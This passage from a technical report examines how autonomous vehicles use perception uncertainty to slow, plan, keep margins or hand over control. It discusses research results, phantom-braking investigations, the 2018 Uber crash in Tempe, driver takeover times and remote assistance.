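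The stopping formula can also set a speed limit. If a car can tell a person in a sheet from a loose cloth only within 20 metres, it can travel at no more than 34 km/h and still stop comfortably in that distance. Most research planners instead adjust the car's speed or path according to a measure of uncertainty.

#### Cutting speed in steps

Michelmore and colleagues tested an early version in the CARLA simulator. Their controller sampled many versions of a Bayesian steering network and measured the share whose steering angle was close to the chosen one. It had three responses:

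- If at least 70% of the samples agreed but mutual information was above 0.45, the car slowed.
- If fewer than 70% agreed, the car slowed and alerted the operator.
- If fewer than 60% agreed, the car braked and told the operator to take control.

The car started 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. In unfamiliar conditions, the estimated probability of a safe run rose from 0.00 to 0.90 with these responses. In familiar conditions it stayed at 1.00, and the car never asked the operator to take over. The researchers had set the thresholds after studying how uncertainty rose as the car approached the obstacle, so they might not work for a different obstacle.

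Manchingal and colleagues put a similar rule into a real vehicle, a driverless racing car built for a student competition. Its random-set network sorted the track ahead into seven classes, from a hard left turn to a hard right, and the software adjusted the requested speed according to the entropy:

| Entropy | Share of requested speed |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
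| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 or more | Throttle cut |

With seven classes, entropy cannot exceed 2.81 bits, so the car kept its full speed until the network was fairly close to guessing. But some serious errors had entropy below the higher thresholds. For example, when the network labelled a hard right turn as an easy left, entropy averaged 2.31 bits, which would cut the speed by only a fifth.

On an ordinary track, the car kept close to its requested speed for about the first 35 seconds, then slowed sharply or almost stopped in some tighter sections. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, entropy often exceeded 2.6 and the speed repeatedly dropped close to zero. The test shows that an uncertainty estimate can control a real car's speed as it drives. But Manchingal and colleagues do not report how many errors the slowing prevented, so the test is weaker evidence that the car was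 safer.

#### Choosing a plan by its worst score

Instead of cutting the speed whenever uncertainty is high, a planner can compare how several networks rate each possible plan. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, called this robust imitative planning. They trained an ensemble on recordings of a competent driver, which in their simulator was CARLA's autopilot. Each network k learned to estimate how likely that driver would be to follow a plan y in a scene x. The cautious version of the planner picks the plan with the highest value of

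minₖ log qₖ(y | x)

Here qₖ is the likelihood from network k, so the formula judges each plan by the lowest score that any network gives it. A second version uses the average score. The two versions can choose differently, as in this invented example, where scores closer to zero are better:

| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on at 50 km/h | −1 | −1 | −10 | −4 | −10 |
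| Slow to 30 km/h | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The average score favours carrying on, while the lowest score favours slowing. If the third network had also given −1 for carrying on, both versions would have carried on, so using the lowest score doesn't help when every network makes the same confident error. It can also be too cautious, because one badly trained network can rule out a good plan. Filos and colleagues mention a compromise that considers the worst part of the range of scores instead of only the lowest.

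They trained the networks in one simulated town and tested them on roads unlike it. These are the percentages of trips that the car completed without an accident or traffic violation:

| Test | One network | Ensemble, average score | Ensemble, lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 74.3% | 84.3% | 87.1% |
| Hills | 70.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
| Roundabouts | 20.0% | 38.0% | 42.0% |
| Busy town | 47.1% | 64.5% | 62.7% |

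Both ensemble versions beat the single network on every test, but neither was consistently better than the other. Judging plans by their highest score reduced success on roundabouts to 6%, which suggests that the benefit depended on how the planner used the ensemble, not just on having more networks. Even the best version failed on most roundabout trips.

Filos and colleagues also looked at 50 scenes that ended in a crash and measured the networks' disagreement four seconds before each one. The disagreement was a useful warning, but the score from a single network was not. A car at 50 km/h travels 56 metres in four seconds, which is enough distance for it to stop comfortably. The researchers also tested the method's forecasts on real recordings from Boston and Singapore, where the errors were smaller than those of earlier methods, but they did not drive a real car.

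#### Keeping a wider distance

A planner can also respond to uncertainty by leaving more room. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) describe a planner that receives a forecast position and a spread for every nearby vehicle. It draws an ellipse that should contain the vehicle's centre with a chosen probability, then enlarges the ellipse to allow for both vehicles' size. For a probability of 95%, the ellipse extends 2.45 standard deviations from the forecast position. A standard deviation of 0.5 metres therefore adds 1.2 metres to the distance the planner must keep, while one of 2 metres adds 4.9 metres, more than the width of a traffic lane.

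Such a planner depends heavily on the spread being right. Shah and colleagues compared two forecasting networks with almost the same design, one of which also used the probabilities of each object's class. In one illustrated scene, the planner drove smoothly with that network's forecasts but swerved aggressively with the other's, which were poorly calibrated. They conclude that passing on class uncertainty helps in complex scenes. However, the recordings behind their driving simulations contained no class uncertainty, so they could not directly test its main benefit.

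*ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) makes the margin grow with epistemic uncertainty. During calibration, the method finds the largest ratio between the network's actual error and its measured uncertainty. During driving, it multiplies the current uncertainty by that ratio to get an error margin. If the ratio were 0.3 metres per unit, an uncertainty of 1 would give a margin of 0.3 metres and an uncertainty of 10 would give 3 metres. A safety filter then makes the smallest change to the planned speed and steering that keeps the vehicle from heading for the obstacle, even if the position estimate is wrong by that margin.

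Researchers trained the perception network of a simulated model racing car on small round obstacles, then tested it on much larger squares, triangles and stars. Each version of the car made 1,000 runs. Two versions used a wider margin, one based on an ensemble and the other on SCOD, a method that estimates uncertainty from a single trained network.

| Safety filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
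|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for uncertainty | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Margin based on SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Margin based on an ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

The ensemble was slightly better than SCOD at distinguishing unfamiliar obstacles from familiar ones, but it was much worse for driving. Its uncertainty rose so much for new shapes that the margin often left the car with no acceptable way forward. A planner therefore needs a measure that rises by a suitable amount, and rankings in tests of unfamiliar objects do not show whether it does.

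The low-uncertainty cases are more worrying. If the network makes a sizeable error during calibration with almost no uncertainty, the ratio becomes very large and the car gets stuck more often. Yun and Azizan therefore removed examples with unusual uncertainty values. When they kept nearly all of them, the SCOD version reached its goal in only 28.3% of runs. But this means the car drove more smoothly partly because calibration left out confident errors. The true distance fell within the SCOD version's margin only 20.6% of the time, which supports this concern. The absence of collisions shows only that the margin was sufficient for these runs.

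In a second simulation, a four-legged robot with a camera encountered a cube in dense fog after training on a sphere in clear conditions. It collided in 97% of runs when it used the ordinary filter and in none when it used either uncertainty-based margin.

#### Falling back on a simpler manoeuvre

When uncertainty is high, the software can also hand control to a simpler routine. Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*, tested this with a simulated lunar rover. The rover's network had been trained to recognise kinds of terrain, but not astronauts, ladders or buildings. The software estimated familiarity by trying to reconstruct the camera image, since it should reconstruct unfamiliar things badly. It could score the whole image or, by filling in missing parts, score each region separately.

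Each version of the rover made 50 runs. The version with no measure of familiarity collided at least once in 70% of them. The version that backed up and turned when the whole image had a low score collided in only 4% of runs, but ran out of time in 90%. The best version used both kinds of score and discarded only paths that crossed unfamiliar regions. It reached its goal in every run, also collided in 4% of them, and was slightly faster on average than the version with no measure of familiarity.

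A car's planner should receive the location of whatever is unfamiliar. Pohland and Tomlin attribute the rover's remaining collisions partly to its narrow view and lack of memory, which meant it could hit an obstacle that had left the camera image.

#### Learning from an expert during training

Uncertainty can also improve a driving system before it reaches the road. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) describes software that learns by trial and error to cross simulated junctions without traffic lights. When its epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty is high compared with recent values, the software follows an expert driving program for several steps. It must then drive without the expert for a while before it can use it again.

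This raised the success rate from 67.0% to 73.5% in fairly dense traffic and from 55.3% to 60.7% in the densest traffic. But when the software could use the expert for up to 75% of training instead of 50%, success in fairly dense traffic fell to 64.2%, apparently because the software came to rely on the expert too much.

The expert was available only during training, so these gains do not show that a car benefits from slowing when epistemic uncertainty rises. Abouelazm and colleagues added a rule to the trained system that stopped the car when uncertainty was high, but the rule used aleatoric uncertainty. It raised the success rate from 73.5% to 76%, an increase smaller than the variation between runs.

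#### How close the tests come to a person in a sheet

| Study | Vehicle | What was unfamiliar | People in the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michelmore and colleagues | Simulated car | Driving conditions | None; the obstacle was a vehicle |
| Filos and colleagues | Simulated car, plus forecasts on real recordings | Road layouts | Not tested separately |
| Pohland and Tomlin | Simulated lunar rover | Astronauts and structures | Astronauts |
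| Manchingal and colleagues | Real racing car | Cone layouts, including fallen cones | None |
| Yun and Azizan | Simulated model car and walking robot | Obstacle shapes and fog | None |
| Shah and colleagues | Car in simulations based on real recordings | Nothing deliberately unfamiliar | Not tested separately |
| Abouelazm and colleagues | Simulated car | Junction layouts | None; the traffic consisted of vehicles |

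Only the racing car was a real vehicle acting on its own uncertainty, and it drove on a closed track without pedestrians. The rover experiment comes closest to the case of the white shape because it included people the network had not been trained on. But the rover only had to steer around them, while a car may have to stop for someone who steps into its path.

### When slowing adds to the danger

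In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that an uncertain AI system should ask for help or take a safe fallback action, because uncertainty can often be reduced before the system makes an irreparable mistake. Plaut also accepts that some uncertainty is irreducible and that risks are sometimes necessary. One of the mathematical results in Plaut's agenda, for systems that cannot ask for help, assumes a fallback that never does any harm, which is not always true of braking.

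A driver following one second behind the car at 50 km/h has a gap of 13.9 metres. If the car brakes at 7 m/s², a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard will hit it at about 35 km/h. If the car brakes at 3 m/s² and the same driver brakes at 7 m/s², the gap shrinks by only about 6 metres and they don't collide. Slowing gently as soon as the shape appears therefore also protects the people behind, while waiting for certainty may leave hard braking as the only option.

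The braking rule can include this risk. Suppose hard braking has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a rear-end collision that costs 1,000 × C. The expected cost of braking needlessly rises from C to 101 × C, which moves the threshold from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. The car should still brake hard for a shape with a 5% chance of being a person, but not for one with a 0.5% chance, where it could ease off and keep watching.

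Where the car would stop also matters. A car that stops halfway across a junction may be in the path of crossing traffic, and one that stops on a level crossing may be in the path of a train. If the route ahead is free, it may be safer to drive off the junction or crossing before slowing down.

The problem is harder on a motorway because the car is moving faster. At 110 km/h, it needs about 171 metres to stop comfortably and 82 metres to stop hard. If it detects the white shape only 45 metres ahead, it will still be travelling at about 82 km/h when it reaches the shape, even if it brakes hard. Slowing would make the impact less severe, but avoiding it would require earlier detection or a clear lane to move into. People on foot are also much rarer on motorways, so the shape is initially more likely to be a cloth or other debris than a person. If the car stopped for a cloth, it would be stationary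 in a lane with drivers approaching from behind at 110 km/h.

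## False alarms and the cost of too much caution

Needless braking matters more when it happens often. Real hazards are so rare that even an accurate detector will raise far more false alarms than genuine ones.

### Hundreds of false alarms for each real hazard

The figures in this example are invented. A car passes 50 objects per kilometre and meets one truly unfamiliar hazard, such as a person in a sheet, every 10,000 km. Its detector catches 95% of these hazards and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of other objects, a rate within the range of the best camera benchmark results, although those count pixels and not objects. Over 10,000 km the car passes 500,000 objects, so the expected numbers are

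false alarms = 500,000 × 0.001 = 500

genuine alarms = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

The detector therefore raises about 526 false alarms for each hazard it catches. Better recall would hardly change this, since a detector that caught every hazard would still raise 500 false alarms for each one. With recall unchanged, cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would reduce the 526 to about 53.

One false alarm every 20 km may be tolerable. Under the braking threshold worked out earlier, a car should slow for anything with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a person, and a 1 in 500 chance is well above that. Slowing to 30 km/h and speeding up again adds about 1.3 seconds, so 500 false alarms would add 11 minutes to roughly 200 hours of driving. On these figures, slowing would be worthwhile unless hazards were rarer than about one per 190,000 km.

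If the car brakes hard instead, and each needless stop has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a rear-end collision, as in the earlier illustration, each stop is about 100 times as harmful as a gentle one. The harm from the 500 false alarms would then outweigh the benefit of catching the hazard by about five to one.

### Waiting for several images

Developers can reduce false alarms by making the car respond only after an object has set off the alarm in several consecutive images. But false alarms, like missed detections, tend to repeat. For example, a mural that gets a high novelty score in one image will probably get one in the next.

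Suppose half of all false alarms persist from each image to the next, compared with 98% of genuine alarms. The software analyses ten images a second and assesses each object over one short run of images.

| Images in a row | False alarms per 10,000 km | Hazards caught | Extra time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 95% | 0 s | 0 m |
| 3 | 125 | 91% | 0.2 s | 2.8 m |
| 5 | 31 | 88% | 0.4 s | 5.6 m |
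| 10 | 1 | 79% | 0.9 s | 12.5 m |

With the white shape 45 metres ahead, the car can wait only 0.4 seconds before comfortable braking is no longer enough, which leaves time for just five images. Waiting for ten images would nearly eliminate false alarms, but the car would miss one hazard in five and have to brake harder for the rest. Waiting helps only if false alarms are less likely to persist than genuine ones.

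### Unexpected braking in Tesla and Cruise cars

Needless braking, known as "phantom braking", is already common. In February 2022 NHTSA (2022) opened an investigation into Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y after 354 complaints of unexpected braking. The investigation covered 695,000 cars when NHTSA (2026) closed it in June 2026. By then the agency had received 1,182 complaints, and Tesla had 25,731 reports.

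Drivers typically described their cars losing 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead. Many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Investigators identified no collisions. Tesla released software updates in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024 and three in 2026 before the case closed. NHTSA took no action against Tesla, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

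The absence of crashes is encouraging, but these were Level 2 systems with a driver at the wheel. Drivers typically overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, which isn't possible when the car is empty or everyone is in the back seat.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had a worse record. NHTSA (2022) began investigating its cars in December 2022, after three crashes and two injuries. By the end of the investigation, NHTSA (2024) had counted 7,632 hard-braking events and determined that Cruise vehicles contributed to 10 crashes. Four of those crashes involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, and caused injuries.

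Cruise recalled the software in its 1,194 cars in August 2024. The recall lists three possible causes of unexpected braking: the software wrongly predicted what a road user following closely would do, the sensors became less precise because that road user was so near, or the software responded wrongly to a perceived risk ahead. Cruise did not think a recall was necessary but agreed to one to resolve the investigation, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

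The totals work out to about one crash per 760 hard-braking events, far below the 1 in 10 in the earlier illustration. But NHTSA counted events by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate, and in many cases there may have been nobody close behind. The risk could be much higher than average when a cyclist is following closely. A planner can allow for this because the car's sensors also cover the road behind it.

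### How often drivers hit automated cars from behind

Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, examined California crash reports from 2014 to 2020. Other road users ran into the back of these early automated test cars 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for human-driven cars fitted with recording equipment. The human rate was 7.6 in business and industrial areas, so part of the gap came from where the test cars drove.

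Goodall found that automated cars were more likely to be stationary than moving when someone hit them. This suggests that where and when the cars stopped at junctions was a more plausible cause of these crashes than sudden braking. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) reports a similar pattern. It classes 32.6% of 322 crashes as rear-end crashes in which the leading vehicle was stopped, and 10.9% as rear-end crashes in which it was slowing down.

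More recent figures are better. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million miles of driverless Waymo travel with human driving in the same areas, counting only crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would report them to the police. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven ones, but there were only 13 such crashes, so the data are also compatible with no difference. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did.

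Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, covered all US operators and found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. Abrupt braking could produce this imbalance, but so could skill at avoiding the car in front. Jang found no sign that abrupt braking was distorting the ratio, because automated cars were not unusually likely to be stationary at impact in these crashes. This is only weak evidence against abrupt braking, since a car that brakes sharply may still be moving when the driver behind hits it.

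Together, the Waymo figures show that an automated car can drive cautiously without an obvious increase in rear-end crashes. They do not show how often the cars brake unnecessarily, or whether the cars slow down in response to epistemic uncertainty.

### The freezing robot

Too much caution can also leave a vehicle unable to move. In 2010 the roboticists Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the "freezing robot" problem, in which a planner classifies every path through a crowd as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres, even though a usable path typically exists.

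Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that uncertainty is not the main reason robots get stuck in crowds, because even a perfect forecast of people's paths can leave no gap. If several people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, it will try to go around the whole group, although the people would have let it through. In one run, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way. Uncertainty can also block the robot's way. A simple forecast assumes that each person will keep walking at the same speed and draws an ellipse around their likely position. The ellipses get larger the further ahead the software looks, until they overlap and block every path.

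Trautman's solution is to forecast the robot's path and everyone else's together, on the assumption that they will make room for one another. The software starts with a separate forecast for each person and for the robot. It then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair at every moment:

1 − α × exp(−d / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the software penalises closeness. With α at 0.9, the factor is 0.1 for paths that meet and close to 1 for paths that stay well apart. In the most probable combination of paths, everyone usually gives way a little, and the robot follows its own path from that combination.

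*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, tested navigation planners over 488 robot runs in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A planner that did not account for people's cooperation was unsafe more than three times as often as the best cooperative planner, which performed about as well as a human steering the robot remotely. A team member had to stay within a few metres of the robot, which probably influenced how people behaved.

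Assuming that people will cooperate is less safe for a car than for a slow robot. People can step around the robot in a cafeteria, but a car at 50 km/h should not rely on a pedestrian to jump aside, and a person under a sheet may not be able to see it coming. *Frozone* (2020) describes a method meant to reduce freezing without assuming cooperation, but acknowledges that freezing is hard to avoid entirely once a crowd is dense enough.

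Uncertainty can still stop a vehicle, and Trautman's result does not rule this out. Yun and Azizan's simulated car often got stuck with no crowd around it because the ensemble's uncertainty made its safety margin too wide, so modelling cooperation would not have helped.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Engineers had decided how the software should treat objects it could not classify, and they had limited the car's braking to avoid false alarms. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents.

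The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 72 km/h on a dry, lit road. Herzberg was walking across the road, away from any marked crossing. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No forecast; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown) | Stationary; not in the car's path |
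| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other (unknown) | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around |
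| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; steering around is no longer possible, and the one-second delay on braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends; the car sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded Herzberg's tracked positions and treated her as a new object. Without those positions, it could not calculate her direction of travel. When a label lasted long enough for a forecast, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. It did not account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary, and the planner ignored the object unless it was directly in the way.

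The delay came from a concern about false alarms. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. It then delayed its response for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator that the delay had begun. If a collision was still avoidable after that second, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed. If not, it would only sound an alert and slow gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

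Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The operator had been streaming a video on a phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk. It accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable, because a system still in development will produce false alarms.

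#### What an uncertainty signal could have changed

The repeated changes of label were themselves a warning. By 4.2 seconds before the impact, the label had changed twice and the car was about 80 metres from Herzberg. With the half-second delay and comfortable braking of the running example, it needed about 77 metres to stop, so it could have stopped just short of her if the planner had started slowing it then. At 2.6 seconds, it was about 48 metres away and could still have stopped in about 38 metres by braking hard.

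It is less certain that a measure of epistemic uncertainty would have been high. A network can give a confident label in one image and a different confident label in the next, and the NTSB does not report the probability the software assigned to each label. It is also unclear how often labels changed for harmless objects. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, so if the labels for bins and parked bicycles often changed in the same way, slowing for every change would have caused many false alarms.

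An uncertainty signal would also have been useless without changes to the rest of the software. The label "other" already marked the object as unknown, and the planner treated it as stationary. The planner could have treated the object the same way after receiving an uncertainty signal. The signal would not have restored the discarded positions or made the operator look up.

Uber fixed several of these faults. Its updated software kept an object's past positions when the label changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. The company also removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could not prevent a crash. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the updated software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres and braked in time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h)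 on a one-mile loop. The delay was therefore unnecessary in those conditions, but the tests did not show how often the car would have braked for nothing at the speed of the Tempe crash.

### Responding in steps

A car can respond to an alarm in steps. It can ease off the accelerator at the first sign of something unfamiliar in or near its path, brake gently if the signal persists, and brake hard only if the evidence is strong or there is little distance left to stop. The racing car that Manchingal and colleagues tested cut its speed in similar steps as entropy rose.

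The costs below continue the invented example and assume that lifting off slows the car by 1 m/s².

| Response | When the car uses it | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Lift off for one second | Alarm in one image | About 0.05 seconds; the gap to the car behind shrinks by less than a metre |
| Brake comfortably to 30 km/h | Alarm in five images in a row | About 1.3 seconds |
| Brake hard | Strong evidence of a person, or too little room for a comfortable stop | Possible collision from behind |

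Over 10,000 km, the car would lift off the accelerator unnecessarily 500 times and brake gently 31 times. Together these would add a little over a minute to its travel time, compared with 11 minutes if it slowed to 30 km/h at every false alarm. Each unnecessary lift-off would reduce its speed by less than 4 km/h, far less than the drops that Tesla drivers complained about, though passengers might still dislike one every 20 km.

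Lifting off the accelerator also lets the car wait for more images without having to brake as hard later. Suppose the car needs one second after the first alarm to establish that the white shape is probably a person. To stop in time, it must then brake at 4.0 m/s² if it has kept its speed, but only at 3.4 m/s² if it lifted off at the first alarm. The gentler braking is closer to comfortable and gives the driver behind more time to react.

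These are calculations, not results from a road trial, and they depend on the alarm coming early enough for the gentle steps to make a difference. Uber's software also had a gentle response, but did not plan to use it until 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

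## Handing over to a driver, a remote assistant or a safe stop

Slowing down gives the car more time to examine the white shape, but more images may not be enough to identify it, and a car that has stopped still needs a way to continue. The fifth premise is that a driver, a remote assistant or the car's own safe-stop procedure can then take over. All of these take time, and at a steady 50 km/h the car reaches the shape in 3.2 seconds.

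### A driver who has stopped watching the road

At Level 3 the driver may look away until the system requests a takeover. UN Regulation 157 sets the rules for one such system, automated lane keeping. The regulation's text, as reproduced by the automotive information service MarkLines, requires the system to manage every situation while it is active, including failures, and to let the driver override it at any time. When the driver must take over, the system issues a "transition demand" and immediately suspends whatever the driver was watching on the car's own screens. If the driver does not respond, the car must be able to stop by itself.

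The regulation gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins that stop, unless a severe failure forces it to start sooner. The system keeps driving in the meantime and must still brake in an emergency. At 50 km/h, a car covers 139 metres in 10 seconds. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), the top speed is 130 km/h under an amendment that took effect in January 2023. At that speed, the car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds.

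Ten seconds is reasonable when the car can foresee the problem, such as the end of a motorway. The white shape is 45 metres away, so the car would reach it in less than a third of that time. The regulation also allows these systems only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists, which excludes the residential street in the example.

#### Takeover times in experiments

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate action, such as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van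 Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles. Drivers took longer if they had been holding a device or looking away from the road. They responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request, and faster if they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment.

Liang and colleagues calculated an average time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. They warn that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in driving simulators, where much of the research takes place.

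The table applies some of these averages to the white shape. It assumes that the car issues the request at 45 metres and keeps its speed, and that the driver's first action is to brake at 7 m/s².

| Driver | Average takeover time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers in the manufacturers' reports | 1.14 s | Stops about 15 metres short |
| Watching a video, with a visual and audible request | 1.97 s | Stops about 4 metres short |
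| Average of the pooled experiments | 2.72 s | Hits the shape at about 35 km/h |
| Younger drivers who had been reading | 3.61 s | Hits the shape at 50 km/h |

A minority of drivers take much longer than the rest to take over, so a car that allowed only for the average would leave them too little time. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, make the same point about the 129 studies they helped to pool. They add that the analysis covered how quickly people took over, not how well.

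A car can give the driver more time by slowing while it waits for them to take over. If the car holds its speed, the driver has to start braking hard within 2.2 seconds of the request. If it starts slowing comfortably to 30 km/h when it makes the request, the driver has 3.9 seconds. Better still, the car could keep braking and stop 6 metres short of the shape, so that the driver would only have to decide how to proceed and would not have to take over in time to prevent a collision.

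#### How well people drive afterwards

A driver who has put a foot on the brake may still not understand the scene. Researchers therefore distinguish takeover time from the time budget, which is the time between the request and the point where the system can no longer handle the situation. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues compare, the recommended budgets run from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, they allow 2.65 seconds for the takeover itself and another 6 seconds to get the car under control and respond.

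The test closest to the running example is by Wu and colleagues, and Liang and colleagues include it in their comparison. Drivers at 60 km/h had 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds to take over. When they had 3 seconds, they took over in 2.07 seconds on average, but the experimenters still recommended allowing 15 seconds.

In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, Sekadakis and Yannis examined driving quality across 51 studies and found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher braking and steering, more wandering within the lane and a moderate increase in crashes. This association doesn't show that reacting quickly causes crashes, because a very short time budget probably both forces a hasty reaction and leaves less room to correct it. The evidence on urgency is less consistent. Zhang and colleagues associated urgent situations with shorter takeover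 times, while Sekadakis and Yannis found that takeover times were 36.7% longer with urgent requests.

An uncertainty signal could give drivers more time to take over if it came early enough. In the simulated crashes that Filos and colleagues examined, disagreement between networks was a useful warning four seconds before the crash. That is longer than the average takeover takes, but shorter than any recommended time budget.

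Requesting a takeover earlier can also fail. Liang and colleagues note that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and decide not to respond. With the hypothetical detector from the discussion of false alarms, a car that requested a takeover at every alarm would make 500 requests in 10,000 km for each real hazard. Most people would stop taking the requests seriously long before the hazard appeared. A driver who has been looking away is therefore a poor safeguard against something as close as the white shape, and the car has to brake on its own.

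### Advice from a remote centre

A robotaxi may have nobody on board who can drive, so the company operating it can provide remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice. The car requests help when it cannot proceed or its software is uncertain how to. It sends a question with images, and sometimes sound, from the scene. The remote assistant answers the question, approves a plan or clarifies what is happening, and the car's software then works out the steering and braking.

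Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives figures for the largest such operation. On 17 February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove more than four million miles a week. The agents respond to requests rather than watching the cars continuously, and the software can use or reject their advice. The median one-way delay between a car and an agent centre is about 150 milliseconds for US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

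Sending a question and receiving the answer takes about 0.3 seconds of network time with a US agent and 0.5 seconds with one abroad. The car can wait 0.4 seconds and still brake comfortably, which would leave a US agent 0.1 seconds to look at the picture, understand it and reply. If the car brakes hard instead, the agent has about 1.4 seconds. If it slows to 30 km/h first, the agent has about 3.1 seconds, which might be enough to answer a simple question if the agent is already looking at the screen.

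Remote assistance is therefore much more useful once the car has slowed or stopped. The assistant can then supply knowledge missing from the training data, for example that it is Halloween and children are wearing sheets. But the assistant works from the car's own images, so if poor light and a long sheet hide whether anyone is underneath, the assistant's judgment is subject to the same aleatoric uncertainty as the network's prediction.

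#### Who is driving

Waymo says its software remains in charge throughout. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that even if the software stays in charge, a remote agent who tells the car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, despite having no steering wheel. An accelerator pedal is also just one input to a car's computer, yet the person pressing it is considered a driver. Koopman suggests that a Waymo car arguably drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds whenever it asks for help.

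The label matters for licensing and legal responsibility. Koopman thinks safety should be judged by whether the car and the agent are safe enough together. That seems right, because a badly chosen question can lead to a bad decision even if the agent answers it accurately, and the software can also accept a wrong answer.

#### What the companies would not disclose

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies with 14 questions about their remote assistance. They were Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The findings are in Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*:

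- All seven companies refused to disclose how often their agents help the cars.
- Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds. May Mobility gave a worst case of 500 milliseconds and Zoox one of 333. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.
- Only Waymo uses agents abroad. They make up half its remote workforce and need a local driving licence, not a US one.
- Tesla's agents can also take direct control and drive a car at up to 10 mph (16 km/h).
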